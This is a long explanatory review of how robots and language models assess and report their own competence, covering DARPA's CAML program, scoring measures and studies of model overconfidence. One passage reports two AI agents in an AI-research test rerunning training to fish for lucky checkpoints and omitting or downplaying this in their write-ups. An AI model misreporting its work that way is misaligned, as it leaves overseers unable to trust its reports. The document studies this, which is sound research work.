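In 2024, Conlon and colleagues tested a wheeled robot in a laboratory that updated its reports during the task. The supervisor's screen showed the robot's position, a map and two labels, one for the expected outcome and one for how well the robot's observations matched its model. In each of ten runs, someone put a cardboard box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, forecast the outcome again and reported "very bad confidence" in reaching the goal within 100 seconds. The supervisor steered it around the box with a game controller and handed back control. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the task by itself.

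Israelsen and colleagues list this work among their studies with human participants, but the supervisor was Conlon, the paper's first author. The runs show that the display and the handover work, but not how someone who did not design the system would react. Operators might also grow impatient waiting for a report, since each new forecast took an average of 46 seconds in the paper's simulations.

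The robot's next users were a six-member crew at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah, where people live for two weeks as if they were on Mars. The robot filmed sites around the station. Before each trip, it reported whether it could reach the area, avoid obstacles and return before its battery ran out. The crew had good reason to want these reports because the simulated communication delay ruled out phone calls to Conlon in Colorado.

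The robot completed every survey the crew requested, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. This is encouraging evidence of the robot's performance but little evidence of appropriate reliance, which also requires people to hold a robot back when it would fail. Pawel Sawicki, the mission's commander, said a system has to be very robust before someone in a spacesuit can use it outdoors. The researchers published the study as *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues, 2025).

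### Showing people clips of an agent

Designers can show people examples of a machine's behaviour and let them judge its competence, instead of describing it to them. SRI tested this in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) with three agents that played Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then jumps onto logs to cross a river. One agent could cross the road but could not jump onto the logs.

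The software chose clips of about five seconds using scores related to those in SRI's later work. For example, some sets showed only the moments an agent rated highest, while others mixed common and rare situations. The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of the 11 kinds of set, always with all three agents side by side, and believed the players were human. They then answered questions such as where each player needed more practice.

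The table compares the answers to that question with where the agents lost lives. A value of 0 means the two matched, and 1 means they were as different as possible.

| Clips shown | Optimised agent | "High-vision" agent | Agent that avoided water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated moments | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Lowest-rated moments | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Rare situations | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
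| Half common, half rare | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One clip of each of six types | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

The choice of clips strongly affected what people believed. Clips of rare situations gave people an accurate view of one agent but a very wrong view of the other two. The mixture of common and rare situations worked best on this question, but other selections were better for judging where the agents spent their time.

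The scores for the agent that avoided water may be too harsh. Viewers could reasonably have said that it needed practice on the river. But the researchers measured the need for practice by lives lost in each area, excluding lives lost by running out of moves. An agent that never enters the river loses no lives there, so that answer would have counted as wrong.

People's confidence in their answers varied little between the selections, though their accuracy varied a lot. They were most confident after one long clip of each agent and least confident after the set of six types. An operator who has watched a misleading video may therefore feel as well informed as one who has watched a good one.

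### People and AI advisers

Recent studies of AI advisers also find that people respond to the confidence a system expresses. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants made decisions with advice from an AI system and were more confident in them when the system's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explanations of the uncertainty had no effect on their confidence or on how much they said they relied on the system.

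This suggests that adding a reason to a report may not improve it. But a robot's operator can often act on the reason, such as by avoiding a wet ramp, whereas a person reading advice may only be able to accept or reject the advice.

Fluent explanations can do harm. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites evidence that English-language models are less accurate when they express certainty. It argues that researchers need to measure not only a model's calibration but also how people act on its words. The participants who followed random robot reports illustrate this need.

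Cautious wording alone does not solve the problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept advice, whether good or bad, without making them more accurate. The paper also reports that feedback on a system's performance can influence people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate. This fits the Colorado result that good driving raised trust far more than reports did.

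People therefore follow stated confidence from both robots and AI advisers, but the improvement in performance is less likely to carry over. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which confidence information did not lead to better decisions, because people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. In the Colorado experiments, people had a good alternative because they could steer through debris that would have thrown the robot off course, or cancel a delivery with little loss. A drone operator with a poor video link may have no such alternative, and would then learn from an accurate warning only that both operator and drone are likely to fail.

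People's views of their own ability also affect whether they take a machine's advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated themselves tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. An overconfident driver might similarly take over from a robot that has correctly reported that it will succeed.

### Warnings that are often wrong

Operators who use a machine every day may also get so used to false alarms that they ignore all its warnings, including the correct ones. Suppose a robot fails on 5 of every 100 tasks, and its monitor warns of 4 of these failures but also raises 10 false alarms. If each of the 14 warnings takes two minutes to check, the operator spends 28 minutes to prevent four failures. That is worthwhile if a failure wrecks the robot, but not if it only delays a package.

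The online navigation experiment was too short to test this, with about eight tasks per person. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) examines the related question of whether operators, especially novices, prefer a robot that requests help to one they have to watch. Its design allows only one intervention per mission, which makes participants easier to compare but prevents the researchers from seeing how people respond to a fifth or tenth request.

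*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* tests a real ground robot with 21 people in conditions closer to daily use. The robot updates its forecasts while it explores, and participants have to divide their attention between the robot and other work. The announcement of the study gives no results.

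## How self-assessments are scored, and what the program demonstrated

Operators tend to follow a robot's reports even when the reports are random, so somebody has to check the reports before operators depend on them. DARPA asked the CAML teams to specify measures for this. Israelsen and colleagues list four, which they take from a 2023 technical report by Rebecca Russell of Draper:

- coverage: has the system found everything that influences its competence?
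- correctness: does it have the right effect for each influence?
- fidelity: does it predict its level of performance accurately?
- reliability: does it keep to the level it stated?

BAE's researchers used the same four names but changed two of the meanings. Planer and Sierchio define correctness as the share of trials in which the software predicts the strategy correctly, and reliability as how often the monitored system meets an operator's requirements.

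### Ten runs, four measures

Suppose a delivery robot makes ten runs in a simulator, where three conditions affect its performance: a wet floor, darkness and a heavy load. Its self-assessment software has identified the first two but not the load. A result of 1 means the delivery succeeded. The last column is the squared difference between forecast and result.

| Run | Conditions | Strategy predicted | Strategy used | Forecast | Result | Squared error |
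|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Short path | Short path | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | None | Short path | Short path | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | None | Short path | Short path | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Heavy load | Short path | Short path | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Dark | Short path | Short path | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 6 | Dark | Short path | Wide path | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 7 | Wet | Wide path | Wide path | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
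| 8 | Wet | Wide path | Wide path | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 9 | Wet | Wide path | Short path | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 10 | Wet, dark | Wide path | Wide path | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |

Coverage is two conditions out of three, or 67 percent.

Correctness in BAE's sense is 80 percent, because the software predicted the strategy correctly in eight of ten runs. Correctness in Russell's sense depends on whether the software has the right effect for a wet floor, which lowers its forecast of success by 20 percentage points, from 0.9 to 0.7. In good light, the robot succeeded on three of four dry runs and two of three wet ones, a drop of only 8 points. Seven runs are far too few to show which figure is closer to the true effect.

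Fidelity comes from the last column, whose average is 0.175.

For reliability, suppose the operator requires 80 percent success on dry floors and 60 percent on wet ones. The robot succeeded 83 percent of the time on dry floors and 50 percent on wet ones, so it met only the dry-floor requirement. Its forecasts averaged 87 percent on dry floors and 63 percent on wet ones, so it was overconfident on both, even though it met the operator's requirement on dry floors.

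### What the Brier score rewards

The average in the last column is the Brier score, by which CAML researchers also judged their learned world models. For *N* forecasts, where *f*ᵢ is the forecast probability and *o*ᵢ is the result, it is

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Forecasting the true probability gives the best (lowest) average score. If a robot succeeds 70 percent of the time, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, while hedging with 0.5 or overstating confidence with 0.9 scores 0.25.

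As Israelsen and colleagues point out, the Brier score does not measure how well a machine does its task. A robot that always fails, and always forecasts failure, scores a perfect 0, so an engineer who tuned a robot for this score alone might end up with one that fails predictably. Israelsen and colleagues also warn that designers could build a machine that exploits loopholes in a competency standard, perhaps by accident if the standard depends only on the machine's rewards.

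DARPA's measures were for machines that did not use their competency reports to improve their own performance. This restriction makes scoring easier, because if a robot turns back whenever it expects to fail, there is no result to compare with those forecasts.

The Brier score also depends on the task. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will average 0.21 if every run has a 70 percent chance of success, but about 0.01 if every run has a 99 percent chance. A useful baseline is therefore the score of a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate. The robot in the table succeeded in 70 percent of its runs, so its baseline is 0.21. The software's score of 0.175 is only 17 percent better.

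### BAE's second-year scores

Planer and Sierchio published scores for MindfuL, BAE's monitoring software, from the second year of the program. The software monitored the network that estimated distances to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car.

| Measure | What the software predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Conditions that control competence | Above 95% |
| Correctness | The single strategy the network would use | 90% |
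| Correctness | The likely distribution of strategies | 100% |
| Fidelity | Performance, from a summary with a few combinations of conditions | 80% |
| Fidelity | Performance, from the full set of learned conditions | 99% |
| Reliability | – | None given |

These scores are high, but it is hard to tell how much they mean. The two-page paper refers readers to workshop presentations for details of the evaluation. It says the team measured the network's competence on its training images, but not whether the scores come from the 40,000 images held back from training. The distinction matters because an earlier version of MindfuL predicted the network's successes and failures far better on training images than on new obstacles.

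The coverage score is measured against a known set of conditions. BAE's researchers generated the images in a simulator and chose the rain, snow, dusk and night themselves. Finding these conditions without being told about them is an achievement for the software, but the score cannot include influences the simulator lacked, such as mud on the lens. It is also unclear what the researchers counted. If they counted conditions, and there were 20 or fewer, a score above 95 percent would mean that the software found all of them, and the paper would presumably have reported 100 percent. They may instead have counted images in which the software identified the right conditions.

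Forecasting a distribution of strategies instead of a single one could reasonably explain the rise in correctness from 90 to 100 percent. Suppose the network uses one strategy for 70 percent of dark images and another for the rest. A forecast of a single strategy for dark images will be right at most 70 percent of the time, but a forecast of a 70–30 split can be exactly right. Planer and Sierchio attribute the difference to the network's "intrinsic variability". A trained network of this kind normally gives the same output for the same image, so the variability probably comes from details that differ between images with the same conditions. The paper doesn't explain how close a predicted distribution had to be to count as correct, and a loose enough criterion would make 100 percent easy to reach.

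The fidelity scores are the hardest to interpret. Planer and Sierchio define fidelity as how often an estimate falls within the expected performance band, measured with the Brier score. But the Brier score is an average squared error, not a share of estimates, and the paper does not give a conversion between the two. The percentage may be 1 minus the Brier score. If so, a forecaster that always gave a 50 percent chance would get 75 percent, and BAE's 80 percent would be only slightly better. The 99 percent would correspond to a Brier score of 0.01. That would be excellent for a network that often fails, but if the network succeeded 99 percent of the time, always forecasting a 99 percent chance of success would score equally well. The paper does not report the network's success rate.

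### The most accurate forecast is the hardest to use

Whatever the conversion, the gap between 80 and 99 percent exposes a problem for operators. The better score required the full set of conditions the software had learned, which is a list of topic shares for each image. Some of these topics have no meaning people can recognise. An operator could not remember such a list or use it to plan a mission.

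BAE could avoid part of the problem by computing the forecast from all the conditions and showing the operator only the result and the one or two conditions that affected it most. The forecast would then be as accurate as the software could make it, though the explanation would be incomplete. This works while the machine is running, but a dispatcher planning tomorrow's trip knows only that it will be dark and probably wet, so the forecast has to use the coarse summary. The 80 percent figure is therefore a better guide to how accurate the software would be for planning, which was one of DARPA's main uses for competency statements.

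### The missing reliability score

Planer and Sierchio describe how MindfuL would help a system meet an operator's requirements. In their example, the network must detect 99 percent of obstacles in time to avoid them when it is sunny. The software recognises sunshine and estimates the chance that the network will mistake a close obstacle for a distant one. If that chance is too high, it offers the operator or the network an alternative. The paper sets the limit at a 99 percent chance of failure, which is probably a slip, since a system that must detect 99 percent of obstacles falls short once its chance of failure exceeds 1 percent.

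A reliability score would need a second figure beside it, showing how much of the work was done. The delivery robot in the table could meet the requirement for dry floors and avoid breaking the one for wet floors by never going out on wet floors. Its reliability would be 100 percent, but four of its ten deliveries would remain undone.

Demonstrating reliability also takes a lot of testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a network detects at least 99 percent of obstacles in sunshine, engineers need to test it on about 300 independent obstacles without a miss. They need another 300 for rain and for each other condition with the same requirement. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent form 1,024 combinations, which would require about 300,000 obstacles. A simulator can supply that many, but a test track probably can't.

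### Testing for conditions nobody foresaw

One of the ten runs in the table had a heavy load. The software had not discovered that load mattered, and that run contributed almost half of the total squared error. If the engineers had also missed this, they would probably have tested only unloaded robots. The robot's scores would then have looked better, with coverage of two out of two and a Brier score of 0.10 on the other nine runs instead of 0.175 on all ten.

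The main difficulty in validating any self-assessment is that people most need a warning in conditions nobody foresaw, and nobody has test cases for those conditions. CAML's answer is also somewhat circular. DARPA started the program partly because ordinary testing had become unrealistic for the people who use learning systems, but engineers need much the same kind of tests to find out whether a self-assessment is any good.

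One reply is that the new tests are easier, because engineers only have to show that the machine's forecast drops when it is about to fail, not that the machine works in every condition. Developers can also run these tests once for many users. This is a good argument for self-assessment, but developers still have no examples of conditions they did not foresee.

They can create substitutes by holding out conditions they know about. For example, BAE could remove every snowy image from the training data and check whether MindfuL warned when snow appeared. Allen used ten simulated environments, which would allow ten such tests. Even if the software passed all ten, it could miss up to 26 percent of new conditions, at the 95 percent confidence level. Adding thousands of images of each environment would not help much, because the relevant sample size is the number of conditions. The calculation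 also treats the ten as a random sample of everything a robot might meet, but people picked them. Having someone outside the project choose the test conditions would reduce this bias, though outsiders can also test only the conditions they think of.

Testing in stages, from simulation to the real world, exposes a system to conditions that nobody chose. Charles River Analytics planned to move from a grid world to a more realistic simulator and then to a campus robot. A real campus has puddles, cyclists and reflections that a simulator would include only if its programmers had added them. Rare conditions take many runs to find, however. If a harmful condition occurs on one run in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of encountering it at least once, and a single failure may look like bad luck.

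Formal methods prove properties of a system mathematically, so they do not depend on a sample of runs. According to Israelsen and colleagues, they can give definite guarantees about a machine's behaviour when chance plays no part. When chance does play a part, as in the doughnut delivery, the calculations become very large and engineers have to accept approximations. The researchers regard such proofs as a complement to their own method. But a proof covers only the conditions that the engineers included in their description of the world.

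The remaining option is to keep checking after the machine enters service by recording each forecast and comparing it with the result. These checks will eventually reveal an influence that everyone missed, but only after it has caused some failures. Held-out conditions and staged tests are worth using first because they find some problems before anyone relies on the machine.

### What the teams demonstrated

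Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that each team would demonstrate its work on its own platform before moving to a military one. The teams reached at least the first stage, using their own robots. For example, the route planner from the project led by Charles River Analytics guided a real robot through a maze and across a building floor. Many of the other published CAML results come from simulators and games.

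BAE's public plans went beyond its published tests. The company delivered its first software in July 2020, when the tests covered image classification and object identification. Julia Filiberti told Avionics International that BAE was also pursuing ground-vehicle navigation, convoys in which vehicles follow a leader, and target recognition in satellite images. She expected that within the year MindfuL would monitor several sensor streams at once, alongside other learning systems on the same vehicle. The scores that Planer and Sierchio published in 2022 still came from simulated camera images. They wrote that continuing work focused on reliability and on helping people control swarms of drones. Competency statements for individual drones would not be enough for a swarm, because the mission's chance of success also depends on whether the drones tend to fail together.

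Researchers at Draper and the University of Colorado had also worked on drones, and published a fuller study in February 2025. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, by Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, applied Generalized Outcome Assessment to a small surveillance drone that had to observe several targets in changing wind. The drone used a learned world model to plan its flight and to forecast whether it would meet the user's goals. The forecasts changed with the drone's ability to meet those goals.

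The paper makes a good case for giving such forecasts to soldiers. Those who fly one type of small drone need only ten days of training, so they may not know how it behaves in bad weather. But the missions were simulated, and the paper treats moving to live aircraft as a challenge for future work. Conlon's *Quantifying and communicating in situ changes to robot competency* describes the Colorado group's test of a related method on a live ground vehicle.

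### How the program ended

In November 2022, researchers from several of the teams met at a symposium on machine self-assessment in Arlington, Virginia. Acharya, Ahmed and colleagues report that it featured ten papers, some about how to measure the quality of a self-assessment. The closing panel included Jiangying Zhou, CAML's first program manager, who had since moved to Raytheon BBN, one of the program's contractors. The account of the symposium mentions no demonstration on a military platform.

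Participants also discussed whether machines need competency awareness at all, and how to divide time between improving a system and analysing its existing competence. The answer depends partly on whether engineers can fix the weakness. If a robot slips on wet floors, better tyres may help more than an accurate forecast of slipping. A forecast is more useful when the cause is hard to remove, as with fog, or when the operator can send another machine.

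DARPA now lists CAML as complete but gives no end date. The first contracts date from September and October 2019, so the planned four years would have ended in autumn 2023. The Pentagon's test office still described the program in the present tense at the end of March 2023. One small part had finished by then. Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project* lists a grant of $135,030 that ran from January 2021 to November 2022.

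DARPA's page for the program contains no results. The agency appears not to have published an evaluation of CAML as a whole, or an account of the planned demonstrations on military platforms. DARPA may have held the demonstrations and kept the results private, or dropped them. Russell's technical report is in the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's research archive. It shares the name *ALPACA* with Charles River Analytics' project, which suggests that Draper and Charles River both worked on that project.

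Even a full set of final reports might not show which approach worked best, because the teams chose their own tasks and BAE's version of correctness measured something different from Russell's. A common test would have required every team to predict the same machine's performance in conditions that none of them had chosen.

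## Language models asked whether they will succeed

The CAML teams had to build extra software to get a competence report from a classifier or a robot. A language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to write replies, can produce one without it. If an engineer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, how likely it is to fix a bug, it will reply with a percentage and a reason. The reply looks much like one of DARPA's competency statements, but the way the model produces it doesn't guarantee that the percentage is accurate.

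### Four kinds of evidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token it could write next, so researchers can look for signs of competence in several places.

| Evidence | How researchers get it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the numbers the network computes as it writes | "Canberra" had a probability of 0.92 |
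| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write how sure it is | "I am 90% sure" |
| Forecast | Ask before the model attempts the task | "I have a 70% chance of fixing this bug" |
| Judgment of finished work | Show the model a result and ask if it is right | "This fix is 85% likely to work" |

These overlap, since a forecast can come either in words or from token probabilities. Token probabilities also depend on how the answer is worded. A model that always names Australia's capital correctly may still give "Canberra" a low probability as the first word, because it could just as well start with "The capital is".

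In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided the wording problem by giving Anthropic's models questions with lettered options. The largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

The researchers used two other measures for open questions. P(True) is the probability the model gives that an answer it has already written is true. This separated right answers from wrong ones, although models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. P(IK), short for "I know", is a forecast of how often the model will answer a question correctly, produced by an extra output of the network trained for this purpose. After training on trivia alone, this output still partly predicted which mathematics and programming questions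 the model would get right, but its probabilities there were poorly calibrated.

These fairly good results came from single questions and from numbers inside the network. People who use coding agents usually ask the agent in words whether it will succeed at a task with dozens of steps.

### Forecasts for coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

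AUROC measures how well a model's estimates rank successes above failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model that gives every success 95 percent and every failure 90 percent ranks perfectly, but it is badly overconfident if it fails half the time.

Newer and larger models were generally neither better at ranking nor less overconfident. Among the Claude models, however, each more capable model was less overconfident. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning for this experiment because a model could otherwise have solved the task there before forecasting whether it would succeed.

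The researchers then asked ten models to solve 499 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified and to re-estimate their chance of success after every command. Only four models' final estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better than their estimates after the first step, though the researchers had expected improvement as the models gathered information about each problem. Anthropic's Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

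*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder problems, whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code. A second agent, built on the same model as the agent doing the work, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. In one version of the final review, the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the solution was correct. The averages given below for that version are calculated from the published changes in the estimates.

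| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate, bug-finding review | about 61% | about 62% | about 47% |
| AUROC, before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models ranked the problems slightly better beforehand than after seeing the finished solution, though with 100 problems the differences may be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent gave a 45 percent chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it could not look up. It gave 82 percent after seeing a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

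Drops in confidence during an attempt were no more useful. Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, below its true success rate. The estimate fell by 46 points in attempts that succeeded and by 38 in those that failed. An engineer who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped sharply would have stopped many attempts that would have succeeded.

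Asking for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell equally for good and bad solutions, so the review added no information about which solutions to trust. With the other two models, they fell further for bad solutions, as an engineer would want, but the difference was not statistically significant. The bug-finding review also cost more, at $0.52 per problem instead of $0.23.

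A standard statistical correction reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error to 1 percent, compared with 30 percent for the bug-finding review. This is less impressive than it looks, since a fixed estimate of 35 percent for every problem would have an error of zero on this set. AUROC is a better measure to track, because the gap between estimated and actual success could also close without any progress in self-assessment. For example, a later model that solved 73 percent of the problems and still gave an average estimate of 73 percent would no longer be overconfident on average.

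Consulting several models may not help either. For 87 percent of problems, the three models agreed before the attempt on whether the solution would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

### Whether experience helps

Barkan and colleagues gave language models the chance to turn down jobs after losing money on similar ones. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. It could decline, or accept and earn $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The earlier contracts and their results stayed in view. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that perfectly predicted its own success would average 50 cents per contract.

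Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline contracts, accepting about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as often as before and made about zero profit. Several other models improved, notably the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, but every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50 percent, regardless of the number of earlier failures.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at ranking the tasks. It already had some ability to tell which ones it would fail, and began to use it once it became more cautious. A model that accepts half the contracts and succeeds on 65 percent of those earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per contract offered. A model can earn more by learning how often it fails, even if it gets no better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

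Training can go further than a few examples in view. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to state at every step its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The tasks were household chores described in text, text adventure games and simulated online shopping. The reward for a stated confidence *c* was

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

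where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is 1 minus the squared error used in the Brier score, so honesty pays best on average.

On recorded attempts, AUROC rose from near 0.5 to 0.68 for chores, 0.72 for games and 0.85 for shopping. But a simple formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, respectively. With the effects of step number and output length removed, the trained model still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so it had learned more than those two factors.

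Hathidara also used repeated attempts at the same tasks to examine what the model had learned. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard one, and always estimates its chance of success at 90 percent on the first and 10 percent on the second. Its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90, but within either task it is 0.5, because the agent gives every attempt at a task the same estimate. The trained model resembled this agent. It recognised from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, with some early signs of that ability in the text games. Its estimates are therefore good enough for deciding which tasks to delegate, but would give little help to someone watching an attempt to see if it is going wrong.

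### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Few models receive training like Hathidara's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests encourage models to guess rather than admit uncertainty, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both reliably answer 60 of them correctly, and on the other 40 their best guess is right one time in four. Model A responds "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. Model B guesses, gets ten more right and scores 70. Model B ranks higher, although it gave 30 false answers and Model A gave none.

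The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With this penalty, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. An operator uses the same rule to decide whether to rely on a confidence score.

| Threshold *t* | Deduction for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
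|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

(The paper prints a deduction of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting doubt. One of the nine was SWE-bench, the source of the software problems in Barkan's experiment. On SWE-bench, a coding agent that submits a doubtful solution may score higher than one that reports finding no solution, and it never scores lower. The researchers want thresholds added to these tests, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence while the main rankings still reward guessing.

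The argument explains models' guessing better than it explains the inflated percentages they state, because most tests don't grade those percentages. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to training on human ratings as another cause, since it rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) asks models whether they will answer difficult expert questions correctly and counts a "yes" or "no" as accurate if it matches the result. A model that gets 20 percent of such questions right could therefore score 80 percent by always forecasting failure.

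### Assessors

Engineers can also predict a model's success from its past results instead of asking it. In 2022, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed assessors, separate models trained to predict how another system will do on a new case. Suppose a coding agent has solved 80 percent of past problems that involved one file and 20 percent of those that involved four or more. For a new problem with five files, a crude assessor based only on those rates would forecast about a 20 percent chance of success, regardless of the agent's own estimate.

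Features like the number of files work only for one kind of task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced 18 scales for rating what any task demands, with written instructions for assigning levels. Because the scales are the same for every task, a model's results on one test can support forecasts for another. The researchers report that an assessor trained on these ratings predicted success well on new cases, including those from tests not used in its training.

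One clear advantage of an assessor over self-report is that its training compares every forecast with a result. But someone has to collect those results, and again for each new version of the model. A language model can give a forecast for any task immediately, and it can read the code first, as in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a described task were a fairly unreliable guide to their success. Success also varied greatly between tasks that used the same dataset, so an assessor that knew only the subject would also do badly. The models' individual answers were more useful. They were poorly calibrated, but in many tasks the more extreme probabilities were more often right, which can help an operator decide when to ignore an answer.

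Self-report and assessors can also be combined. Hathidara's trained model learned from results to recognise the tasks it would fail, so it had in effect become its own assessor. When deciding whether to delegate a task, an assessor is probably the safer choice if a good record exists. For a new kind of task, the model's own forecast may be the only evidence available, preferably lowered by the amount the model has overestimated itself before.

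### Reports of finished work

Agents increasingly write up their own results, and a reader may rely on the write-up without repeating the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither agent had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after adjustments for slower training and for improvements outside the rules. Fable 5's method made no real improvement.

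The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten runs will score about 53. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both agents also presented their methods as newer than they were.

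Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, and the evidence comes from one task. The case differs from the failed forecasts for coding tasks, where a reviewer that misses a bug may lack the information it needs. These agents had the information in their notes but left it out of their write-ups, so better self-assessment would not fix the problem.

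A truthful report of success can also mislead if it is unclear what counts as success. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

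The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so these figures don't describe easy questions in general. Still, a high success rate on single tries doesn't mean a model will be right every time, as with a robot that has to get through a whole trip. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent will manage the next task of the same kind.

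### Do the words reflect self-knowledge?

Engineers specified how BAE's software and the delivery robot computed their forecasts, and they could trace a wrong number to a wrong model of the world. A language model produces "I am 90 percent sure" in the same way as the rest of its text, and the same training shapes both. If that training rewarded confident text, the model will tend to write confidently regardless of its ability.

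Hathidara's experiment shows that training can greatly change an agent's reports of its own ability while leaving that ability about the same. In the version where the agent practised on live household tasks, training cut its calibration error from 42 percent to below 12 percent without making it worse at the tasks. Training that rewarded boasting could presumably increase the error by as much.

A model may contain information about whether it will succeed that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Before training, the spread of the Qwen model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did on all three kinds of task. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in 2022. Training on human feedback appeared to harm their models' calibration, but adjusting a single temperature setting largely restored it on several tests. After Hathidara's training, stated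 confidence predicted success better than the spread did, so a model can learn to put more of this information into words.

It is harder to show that the information is about the model itself rather than about how difficult a task is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting which questions it could answer than which questions the other could answer. This is direct evidence of some self-knowledge, but the effect was small, and later work found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting whether their own answers were correct.

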